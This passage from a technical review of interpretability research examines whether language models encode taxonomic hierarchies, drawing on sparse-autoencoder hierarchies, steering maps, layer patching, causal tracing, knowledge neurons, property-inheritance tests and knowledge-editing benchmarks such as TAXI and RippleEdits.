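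In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on six kinds of autoencoder, using images instead of text. For most of the autoencoders, they linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature usually fired when the specific one did. For the hierarchical autoencoder, they used the links built into its design. The table gives averages for four of the six, trained on vectors from CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

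| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits on active features | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

The hierarchical autoencoder has the most features in its hierarchy because its design puts them all there. Grandien and colleagues found that its child features almost never responded to a narrower range of images than their parents did, and concluded that the imposed hierarchy lacked semantic meaning. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy on CLIP because similar features seldom fire together. The hierarchical autoencoder's result may not hold for text, where Muchane and colleagues show many readable examples, though they chose those examples themselves.

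The ordinary autoencoder is better evidence for a tree because its design does not impose one. About a third of its features formed a hierarchy. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled one another more than randomly chosen features did. Parents still tended to fire weakly when their children fired strongly, which the team calls a soft form of absorption.

### Nested features without is-a links

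Even when one feature fires only where another does, its subject need not be a kind of the other's subject. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs by comparing when features fired in their largest dictionary for one of the models. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Hash browns are a food, but Coltrane is not a kind of jazz; texts about him are usually about jazz, and texts about jazz are about music. The Coltrane chain is therefore closer to a subject heading than to an is-a tree. Muchane and colleagues also found "divorce" under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area".

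In Grandien and colleagues' images, one parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which share the word "pool" and little else. The team attributes the grouping to CLIP's training on text.

Nested features can affect a model's predictions without forming a taxonomy. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through the training of two small Pythia models and linked them by how much their firing overlapped. They found about 50 broad features in each model that had lasted through most of training. When they switched off these features in the smaller model, its prediction error rose by 0.90 nats. Switching off equally broad features that had not lasted raised it by 0.57, and switching off narrow features hardly raised it. In the larger model, however, narrow features mattered more than the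 broad ones that had not lasted, so being high in the hierarchy did not by itself make a feature important.

In this core group, 99.6 per cent of the links joined features that fired in overlapping contexts, with neither feature's contexts strictly containing the other's. The features that contributed most to prediction marked the boundaries between bytes of text. A hierarchy with such features near its root is a poor match for a zoological taxonomy.

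### The 26 animals

The closest test of a biological taxonomy is in an appendix to *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The team grouped features that respond to the same parts of a prompt. They ran prompts through Gemma 2 2B with ready-made autoencoders at each layer and kept the five strongest features for each token. They then linked features in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9, and dropped features that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. The remaining groups often corresponded to something recognisable, such as China or the relation "capital city". When the team switched off the China group and boosted the Nigeria group, the model named Abuja as China's capital. Such swaps worked 96 per cent of the time across three kinds of question about countries.

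For the appendix, they asked for the class, order and family of 26 animals. The group of features for an animal was generally smallest when the question was about its class. The order group contained the class group plus more features, and the family group contained the order group. They then compared animals by the share of features their family groups had in common. Clustering on this measure recovered the classes very accurately but made notable mistakes with orders and families.

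Deng and colleagues left these results out of the main paper because the model could not answer the questions perfectly and steering with the groups worked poorly. So the evidence that these groups control answers covers the questions about countries but not the taxonomy.

The clustering is better evidence for a taxonomy than the nesting, because it compares animals with one another, while each nested group belongs to a single animal. The angelfish group for "class" lies inside the angelfish group for "family", but this does not identify a "fish" group that all fish share. The family group could be larger because it includes extra biological detail, or because family names are rarer and harder to produce. To test this, researchers could ask about the same animals using questions whose answers become rarer without becoming more specific. The clustering also has another possible explanation,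 since animals in the same class tend to appear in similar texts.

### A library catalogue for concepts

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, comes with a taxonomy of its concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it to make its predictions partly through named concepts. They collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a second model to mark which concepts apply to each passage of the training text. Each concept has a vector in Steerling-8B, and its contribution to the score of every possible next token can be calculated exactly. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept by editing its contribution.

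The catalogue arranges these concepts under Library of Congress headings. The model uses the concepts in its computation, but the headings only record how people sorted them. If a librarian moved a concept about grain tariffs from economics to British history, the concept's vector and the model's answers would stay the same. The catalogue's economics heading is therefore not evidence that the model groups economics concepts together.

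### The missing control

The most direct way to test whether the features form a tree is to measure how well they fit the real tree, then repeat the measurement on perhaps a thousand shuffled trees of the same shape. For the 26 animals, researchers would keep the number and size of the classes, orders and families, but assign the animals to them at random. The shape has to stay the same because small trees are easy to match by accident. A random split of four animals into two pairs is right one time in three, while a random split of eight into two groups of four is right one time in 35.

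Grandien and colleagues come close to this by comparing their scores with those of randomly chosen features and links, but they don't shuffle a known tree. *TaxoSAE* (2026) starts from a known taxonomy and includes a baseline that randomly assigns an ordinary autoencoder's features to the categories. This can show that having the right features matters, but it leaves the taxonomy unchanged. Deng and colleagues report no such control for their animals.

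If the biological tree fits the features better than shuffled trees do, that would show only that the features carry some information about which animals belong together, and word statistics could provide that. A harder test would also compare it with trees of the same shape based on habitat or on how often the animals' names appear together in text. The most useful test cases are animals that these trees group differently, such as whales, which belong with bats by class and with sharks by habitat. If whales share more features with bats than with sharks, even for questions that don't mention biology, the biological tree has some support that habitat can't explain.

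## Do the levels of a hierarchy have a place and a causal role in the model?

Two experiments changed a model's hidden states instead of only reading a tree from its vectors. Sakata and colleagues tested whether the tree affects the model's answers. Almeida and colleagues examined in which layers general and specific concepts have the most effect.

### A map from child to parent

Sakata and colleagues treat each step up a tree as a relation, such as the one from Japan to Eastern Asia. For each step in each tree, they computed a linear map

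R(s) = W·s + b

Here, s is the hidden state at the end of the child's name in a middle layer, and R(s) approximates the vector for the parent's name in a later layer. To get W, the team measured how small changes in s affect the later vector in the model's own computation and averaged the results over eight examples, rather than training W as a classifier.

They then ran the map backwards to find the direction in which a parent's children should point:

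v(parent) = W†·(o − b)

where o is the parent's vector and W† is an approximate inverse of W. They averaged v over examples and scaled it to length 1. Their first score, Accuracy, is the share of items whose hidden state has its largest dot product with the right parent's v. It shows whether the parent can be read off. The second score, Causality, shows whether editing the vector changes the answer. Given the prompt "Paris is part of", the team replaced the hidden state h at "Paris", in every layer, with

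h + β·|h|·(v(Germany) − v(France))

where β sets the strength of the push. They counted a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

They split each tree just below its root so that the test items would be new. For locations, they computed the maps from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa. Their main prompt is a multiple-choice question with five options, and the other is an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is part of". The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

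| Tree | Accuracy, multiple choice | Causality, multiple choice | Accuracy, sentence | Causality, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

In the multiple-choice test, two simpler methods did worse on every tree. One used the average of the children's vectors, and the other was an ordinary linear classifier, which had the advantage of being trained on some of the test data.

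Steering made the model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but it failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. The method also scores each step separately, so the steps may not form a consistent chain. It correctly placed dolphins under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then chose fish as the next level up. A model can therefore have a usable direction for each link even when the links are inconsistent with one another.

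### The one tree of subject headings

Research topics, which come from OpenAlex, are the only subject headings among the five trees. With sentence prompts, they came last on both measures in all four models, not just Llama 3.1 8B. The only exception in the multiple-choice results was Qwen3 14B, the largest model, where steering worked for 24 per cent of research topics and 12 per cent of organisms.

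The size of the topic tree does not explain its low scores. The location tree has as many levels and six times as many items at the bottom, yet it scored much higher.

Another possible explanation is that the models hadn't learned where the topics belong. Sakata and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping only items that a model had placed correctly in the multiple-choice test. In Llama 3.1 8B, 389 of 461 bottom-level organisms passed, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics did. If Llama chose at random among the five options whenever it hadn't learned the answer, about a third of the topics that passed would be correct by chance, compared with about 5 per cent of the organisms. These chance passes would lower the topic scores, since the hidden state wouldn't be expected to point to the right parent.

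Guessing can't be the main reason, though. Few guesses would be correct in all four models, yet on the topics that all four had placed correctly, Llama's Accuracy was still only 0.53. Its Causality was 0.12, well below the 0.35 in the table. The score may understate the effect of a push on items the model knows well, because a push that raises the new parent from 1 to 30 per cent counts as a failure if the old one still has 60. But limiting the organisms to those that all four models had placed correctly hardly changed their result, which went from 0.57 to 0.53.

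Some of the errors on research topics are disagreements about where a subject belongs, not factual mistakes like classifying a dolphin as a fish. The method matched OpenAlex in placing "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior" under information systems, and information systems under computer science. It then put computer science in the social sciences. OpenAlex puts it in the physical sciences, but it could reasonably go under several headings.

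The sentence prompts also used "is a" for research topics, although information retrieval, for example, is not an information system. Five worked examples in the prompt showed the model what kind of answer to give. The higher Causality with these prompts shows that researchers can fairly often change which heading a model gives a topic once the prompt has set up that task. It doesn't show that the model uses those headings when it answers questions about the topics themselves.

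### Reading transfers between trees, steering mostly does not

If a model represented "one level up" in one general way, a map computed from organisms should also work for locations. Sakata and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by computing the map on one tree and using it on another. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of trees, but steering with the map worked much less often, and for some pairs almost never.

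Reading may transfer between trees simply because "Tokyo" and "Japan" occur in similar texts, which would make their hidden states similar already. The vector for "Japan" comes from the name "Japan" whichever tree supplied the map, so any map that roughly preserves similarity would match the two. Steering also requires the later layers to respond to the direction of the push, and the directions they respond to evidently differ between trees.

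They also occupy a small part of the space. To compute W†, the team kept only the strongest k dimensions of W. The scores were highest when k was about 150 to 250, while the hidden states have between 3,072 and 5,120 dimensions. The dimensions that matter for one step overlapped more with those for other steps in the same tree than with those for steps in other trees.

The trees differ in the kinds of things they contain as well as in subject, so this result doesn't establish that models keep biology apart from geography. Sentences about people almost always differ from sentences about companies, whatever the subject of the text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need trees that differ in subject but contain the same kind of thing, such as economists and zoologists.

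Sakata and colleagues also report that the trees have a similar shape even though they lie in different dimensions. They compared the clusters and loops that form among the concept vectors as one links points that are farther and farther apart. The average difference was 1.88 between two trees and 4.87 between a tree and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. Some of that gap may come from differences in processing. The team passed the concept vectors through the inverse map, averaged them and scaled them to length 1, but took the hidden states for the nouns directly from the model. Concept vectors from a shuffled tree would have been a fairer comparison.

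### Are specific concepts in earlier layers?

Almeida and colleagues asked whether the levels of a hierarchy correspond to different layers. They sampled 1,300 WordNet nouns for animals, food and trees. They used Grok-3, a language model from xAI, to arrange these into hierarchies and write prompts for 892 of the nouns.

One source prompt is "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and its target prompt is "The color of a cherry is". The team took the hidden state at "turmeric", put it in place of the hidden state at "cherry" in one layer, and measured how much the score of "yellow" rose. They repeated this for every layer and summarised the result as a centre of gravity, the average position of the five layers with the largest rises:

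centre of gravity = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w₅ℓ₅

ℓ₁ to ℓ₅ are the layer numbers, and each weight w is proportional to the exponential of the rise in that layer. A layer whose rise is two units larger therefore counts about seven times as much. A concept's centre of gravity is the average of those of the nouns under it. The team compared 30 broad concepts with the concepts directly below them. The table gives the percentage of lower concepts whose centre of gravity was earlier than that of the concept above them.

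| Model | Animals | Food | Trees (plants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 71 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50 | 63 | 69 |

The team's main result is that more specific concepts come first in about 61 to 78 per cent of cases. That range covers 12 of the 18 combinations, and the other six run from 22 to 89 per cent. The tendency was significant in 16 combinations under one statistical test and in 14 under the other.

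Those tests probably overstate the evidence because they treat the comparisons as independent. The 45 comparisons for plants involve only six broad concepts. If one of these has an unusually late centre of gravity, all the concepts below it count as coming earlier. This may be why the figure for plants is 22 per cent in one model and 89 per cent in another.

The team found no consistent order when they patched single attention heads instead of whole layers, and the percentages ranged from 0 to 80. They take this as a sign that concepts are spread across heads.

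Even a reliable order would not amount to a hierarchy. "Spaniel" might peak before "dog" because specific words generally peak before general ones, in which case "spaniel" should also peak before "beverage". The team didn't test this by comparing concepts from different branches. Word frequency may also matter, since they found an association with it in six of the 12 combinations they could check.

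The hierarchies came from Grok-3, a language model. The team preferred its arrangement to WordNet's, which puts "yolk" directly under "food", because they thought the other models were more likely to draw the same distinctions as Grok-3. This is a sensible way to find a hierarchy if there is one, but it makes the result weaker evidence that models share the human tree.

### What a successful patch locates

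Almeida and colleagues describe their result as the order in which models store concepts, but the patched answers are properties such as colours. No example requires the model to say whether turmeric is a spice, so the centre of gravity shows when a property of turmeric is available, and the category may play no part. The source prompt in the turmeric example also contains the answer, so the hidden state at "turmeric" could have picked up "yellow" from earlier in the sentence, without any stored fact about the spice.

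Patching would not locate the stored fact even without this problem. Suppose that the feed-forward weights of layer 10 supply the colour of turmeric. Replacing the hidden state of "cherry" with that of "turmeric" at layer 3 can change the answer, because layer 10 then adds turmeric's colour. The same patch at layer 12 can also change it, because the hidden state already contains the colour. At layer 25 the patch may do nothing if attention has already moved the cherry's colour to the last token. The patch can therefore work before or after the layer that holds the fact, and the layer where it has the most effect depends partly on when attention moves information from the noun to later tokens.

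Steering results are limited for the same reason. Sakata and colleagues pushed the hidden state in every layer at once, so their Causality score shows that later computation responds to the parent's direction, but not which weights link Paris to France.

### Bird facts and car facts

In an earlier study, *Beyond Individual Facts*, Burger, Hu and Le (2024) looked for the levels of a taxonomy using whole facts. They had two OpenAI models generate about 120,000 statements on birds, dogs, human organs and car parts. The bird facts cover eight levels, from the American crow up to eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The facts at each level exclude the level below, so the facts about vertebrates are not about birds.

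They applied causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore method, to three GPT-2 models. For each level, they ranked the layers by how much restoring them helped, then calculated the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings. In GPT-2 XL, the average correlation was 0.82 among levels of the bird taxonomy, 0.76 among levels of the dog taxonomy, and 0.79 between birds and dogs. Birds and dogs each correlated at only 0.11 with a mixed set of facts from earlier research.

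Burger and colleagues see some evidence here that related facts rely on similar layers, but the other comparisons make this doubtful. Facts about different organ systems had a correlation of 0.56 with each other and 0.66 with facts about cars. In the smallest model, GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was 0.92 among bird facts and 0.91 between bird facts and car facts. The mixed facts came from a different dataset, so they may differ from the rest because of how their sentences were written.

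The levels showed no sign of being arranged in order through the model. From the crow up to the eukaryotes, the most important feed-forward layers were 5, 4, 16, 5, 15, 15, 5 and 11. The team concluded that they couldn't assign individual categories to particular layers. They studied only small models, and the largest could complete only 20 to 23 per cent of the statements.

### Editing a fact where tracing doesn't find it

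Causal tracing has a more general limitation. Meng and colleagues' successful edits seemed to confirm that facts were stored where tracing had found them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and rewrote each fact at nine different layers using Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, which makes a small change to one feed-forward matrix.

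If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

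ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

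They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where hidden states carry the information. Editing tests where a change can alter the answer, and the best place for that change may have had little to do with the original fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025) questioned whether successful edits are evidence of location in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in a seven-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick the heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to 16 of these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence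 that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as adjusting heads throughout the model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The earlier difference had come from the quality of the edits. Truthfulness is a general tendency, and a single fact may be harder to control from an arbitrary place. Still, ROME's edits to single facts also succeeded in nearly every layer of GPT-J.

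### Do "knowledge neurons" hold knowledge?

Dai and colleagues (2022) made the most specific claim about storage. They proposed that a model stores a fact in a few feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. To find these neurons, they raised each neuron's activation in steps, as Chen and colleagues later did for academic subjects.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Grammar was about as concentrated as facts and was in the same upper layers, so the method doesn't single out stored facts. When they switched off the plural neuron, the probability of "scattered" also fell. That word usually goes with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting",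 so the neuron seems to follow word statistics more than a rule.

The neurons also had a limited effect on the model's answers. Suppressing them changed the model's choice of word in at most 5.2 per cent of the grammar tests. In other researchers' tests on facts, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7 to 48 per cent of the time.

ROME is far more reliable on the exact statement it edits, but Niu and colleagues found that the change often doesn't carry over to related or reworded statements. They edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which they say don't count as knowledge.

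That conclusion depends partly on what we call knowledge. A model might store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two associations, and ROME might correctly find and change one of them. Elhelo and colleagues found that models learn a fact separately for different question formats, which makes this plausible. The failed edits show that the stored item is narrower than the fact as people understand it, but not that it is outside the feed-forward layers.

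*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises a different objection. It repeats Dai and colleagues' search on 20 prompts in one layer and finds largely the same neurons for unrelated facts. Eight neurons turned up in at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, while switching off attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. On this account, the neurons affect which information gets through rather than storing it. The sample is small, but the objection applies to any search that equates a large effect on the answer with storage.

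It also applies to the single neurons that Yona and colleagues found for people and places. These neurons differ between entities and respond to misspelled names, acronyms and names in other languages, so they are much more specific than the neurons in *Darkness Visible*. Suppressing one blocks recall of facts about its entity. But this would happen whether the neuron held the facts or only identified the entity for later layers that hold them.

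Other researchers still think that feed-forward layers are the main store. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the results of probing and editing strong evidence for this view. It also cites findings that the number of facts a trained model can hold grows with its size at close to the best possible rate. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) keeps the idea of a store but proposes features as a better unit than single neurons. Models store more facts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to serve several facts, and each fact may be spread over many neurons. The paper reports that features affect the model's recall of facts more than neurons do.

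These disputes matter for anyone who wants to change what a model knows. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on unlearning, treats the apparent location of knowledge as only one consideration in choosing where to intervene. The editing studies support that caution even for a single fact, whereas a subject heading covers thousands of facts.

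## Do facts about a category pass down to its members?

A model that organized facts in a tree would need to store fewer of them. Suppose a model stores facts about 1,000 kinds of mammal, including 20 properties that all mammals share. Storing every property with every mammal takes 20,000 facts. A tree needs only the 20 properties, stored once at "mammal", and 1,000 links that mark each kind as a mammal. The model would then have to infer that whales are warm-blooded from the facts that whales are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. Researchers can test this without knowing where a model stores facts, by moving an animal to another category and checking whether its properties change too.

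### The same hypothesis about people

Psychologists tested this idea on people long before language models. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic recount the debate in *Semantic Memory Redux*. In 1969, Collins and Quillian proposed that human memory contains a network of categories joined by is-a links, with each property attached to the highest category it applies to. Lower categories hold only what is special about them, including exceptions such as penguins not flying. To confirm that an Airedale terrier breathes, a person would have to climb from Airedale to dog, then to mammal and animal. Each step should take time, so people should confirm "an Airedale is a dog" faster than "an Airedale is an animal", a prediction called the distance effect.

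Collins and Quillian found the distance effect, but later researchers often didn't, or doubted that climbing a hierarchy caused it. Someone who learned at school that whales are mammals can remember the sentence. How typical an animal is of its category also affects how fast people respond, which a plain network of links doesn't explain. A rival theory, which predicts no distance effect, held that people store each concept as a set of features and check whether Airedales have the features of animals.

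Murphy and colleagues taught students new four-level hierarchies to remove the influence of prior knowledge, then timed the students as they judged sentences.

| Experiment | What the students learned | Effect of a longer distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes with nested features (all dotted shapes were green, for example) | None |
| 2 | Names for nested categories of artificial bugs | Faster answers |
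| 3 | A diagram of the tree, with nothing about the categories themselves | Faster answers |
| 4 | Separate sentences, such as "All ZIMs are HOBNIKs" | Slower answers |

Only the fourth experiment produced the predicted pattern. Students took 3.3 seconds to confirm a sentence they had learned, 5.3 seconds when they had to combine two sentences, and 6.9 seconds for three. In the other experiments, students seem to have found shortcuts. The broadest bug categories had a single defining feature, the bug's shape, so they were quick to check. In the third experiment, students could remember whether a name was on the left or right of the diagram. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can climb a hierarchy but avoid it when they have an easier way. But their students had learned the categories in one session, and years of use might organise memory differently.

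Reaction times are little help with language models, because a transformer sends each token through the same number of layers whatever the question. But the two explanations also apply to models. A model could extend a property from dogs to corgis because corgis are dogs, or because the two have similar vectors.

### If dogs are daxable, are corgis?

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They told models that dogs are "daxable" and asked whether corgis are daxable. The word is invented, so a model can't have memorised the answer. In an earlier study of people, Sloman (1998) found that participants extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

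The team took 2,016 category-member pairs, such as bird and robin. For each category they added an equal number of non-members, half of them very similar to the category and half very different. One measure of similarity used word vectors from text, with a separate vector for each meaning of a word. The other used human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. On the second measure, a bee resembles the bird category more than a penguin does (0.92 against 0.82), so a model that relied only on similarity would get both wrong.

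They scored each answer by

P = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

where p is the model's probability for that word. An answer counts as correct if P is above 0.5 for a member and below 0.5 for a non-member. With similarity measured from text, the four models were right in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. With similarity from human judgements, they were right in 79 to 85 per cent. They also mostly answered "no" when the properties in the two halves of the question differed, so they weren't just agreeing that corgis are dogs.

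Category membership and similarity therefore both affect the models' answers. On average, the models were more inclined to say "yes" when the pair was similar, for both members and non-members. For most models, similarity changed how strongly they favored an answer more than which answer they favored. Average P was largely above 0.5 for members, even dissimilar ones, and seldom above 0.5 for non-members.

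### What "entangled" means

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for a part of the hidden state that carries category membership and nothing else. They used distributed alignment search, an intervention that learns which directions to copy from one run of the model into another:

new state = old state + P(other state − old state)

Here P is a projection that keeps only the chosen directions. Suppose the model is answering whether orchids are daxable, given that birds are. The team copies those directions from a run about birds and robins and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the directions represent "is a kind of", the answer should change from "no" to "yes". The method worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

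They learned the directions from a balanced mix of pairs, then tested them on new mixed pairs and on a set of only hard pairs. The hard pairs were dissimilar members, such as penguins, and similar non-members, such as bees. The table gives the results using human judgements of similarity.

| Model | Correct answers without intervention | Correlation of "yes" with similarity | Successful swaps, mixed pairs | Successful swaps, hard pairs |
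|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Swaps should work equally well on hard and mixed pairs if the directions carry only membership, but they worked less often on hard pairs. The same happened with similarity from text, though the drop was only 3 to 5 points. Rodriguez and colleagues call membership and similarity entangled, meaning that the directions the model uses to determine whether a robin is a bird also reflect how much it resembles one. An engineer who adjusts them to change an animal's category will also change its apparent similarity to other things.

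The size of the drop is hard to interpret. On mixed pairs, swaps succeeded about as often as the models answered correctly on their own, so the directions may carry over the models' mistakes, which are probably more common on hard pairs. The drop would still be an effect of similarity, but a purer signal of membership might exist in directions the search didn't find.

As in Saxe and colleagues' network, similarity affects how far a new property spreads. The result also shows that models can pass a property down from a category to its members. But the prompt supplied the property, so the model only had to supply the fact that corgis are dogs. The statement "whales are warm-blooded" probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model may have stored it as a separate fact.

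### Turning a cobra into a dog

Editing tests examine stored facts more directly. If a model stores properties once per category, then changing "a cobra is a snake" to "a cobra is a dog" should be enough to make it say that cobras bark. If it stores them separately for each animal, it should call the cobra a dog but still give it the properties of a snake.

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) built a benchmark for this called *TAXI*, with 976 such edits to animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. After each edit, they asked multiple-choice questions about the subject's properties. Some properties, such as barking, should change with the category, while others are shared by the old and new categories and should stay the same. They edited Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) and by ROME, Meng and colleagues' method. They also tried putting the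 new category in the prompt, with an instruction to imagine it, without changing the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | New category in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on properties. The unedited model does worse on properties that should change, because the wrong options include the old properties. Fine-tuning almost always changed the category, but the new properties followed no more often than chance. With ROME, they followed in 43 per cent of cases, although the edit mentioned none of them. Some properties were therefore inherited, but far fewer than in a tree that stored each property only once.

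The 19 people in the study were nearly twice as accurate as the best method, but they were told to imagine the new category. Their results should therefore be compared with Llama 2's when its prompt also stated the new category. Even then, Llama 2 got fewer than half of the changed properties right. It was evidently poor at reasoning from a strange premise, regardless of what its weights contained. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a newer model might do better. ROME's partial success also has two possible explanations. It may have changed a link that properties depend on, or moved the cobra's vector towards dogs in general. Powell and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't test dog-like animals that aren't dogs.

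Training on an entire new taxonomy also leaves traces of the old one. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes models that learned one set of categories and then a conflicting set with the same members. They gradually lost the ability to generalise within the old categories, but they generalised less well within the new ones than models that had never learned the old. The paper attributes this to a residue of the old category in each member. In a pure tree, replacing a member's link to its category should remove the old category's influence, so the residue suggests that the old categories had also shaped how the models represented the members.

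### Ripple effects in a knowledge graph

Most facts aren't about categories, so other tests measure whether an edit reaches connected facts in a knowledge graph. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known one, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL for four of their six tests. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

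| Test | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | 26.5 |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | Carminowe's profession is now that of a sibling of Prince | 37.9 |
| Composition with a fact that leads to the subject | Carminowe is now a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 37.7 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same | 37.6 |

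The edits often failed to change related facts that should have changed, and often altered facts that should have stayed the same. Larger models did better, but methods that change the weights still averaged only 38 to 66 per cent across all tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. With Llama 7B and popular subjects, it raised accuracy on logical generalisation from 22.0 to 57.2 per cent and on relation specificity from 20.6 to 78.0 per cent.

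Most of these failures suggest that the edit did damage, so we can learn little from them about how the facts were connected before it. If the model had simply stored connected facts separately, it should have kept giving its old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models, and the old answer appeared in only 20 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, the model gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or something like "unknown".

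### What newer editing methods achieve

Editing methods have improved, mostly because researchers now specify which related facts should change. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to spread an edit and calls logical generalisation the hardest part of RippleEdits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates related facts that should change and collects others that should stay the same. The method then plans all the changes together and skips an edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1 per cent on logical generalisation, against 63.1 for the best of nine other methods, and 72.4 per cent on relation specificity, against 58.7.

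Huang and colleagues gave the related facts to every method they compared, so these figures don't show that one edit spreads by itself. *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit, an established method, scored 21 per cent on logical generalisation in a test of 100 single edits to popular subjects. In Huang and colleagues' test, it scored about 60 per cent on all three models. The two tests differ in other ways, but the extra facts probably account for much of the gap. In that case, the links between facts came largely from the researchers' rules, and the model only had to store more edits.

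*SUIT* also reports a score of exactly zero for three methods on the Paisley Park type of composition. That is odd, because the answer to such a question is always the new object, so a model could answer correctly by repeating "Carminowe". Older methods scored up to 39 per cent on the same kind of question, so the set-up may partly explain the zeros. Copying can also inflate scores. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9 per cent of the RippleEdits questions it used to test propagation, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact.

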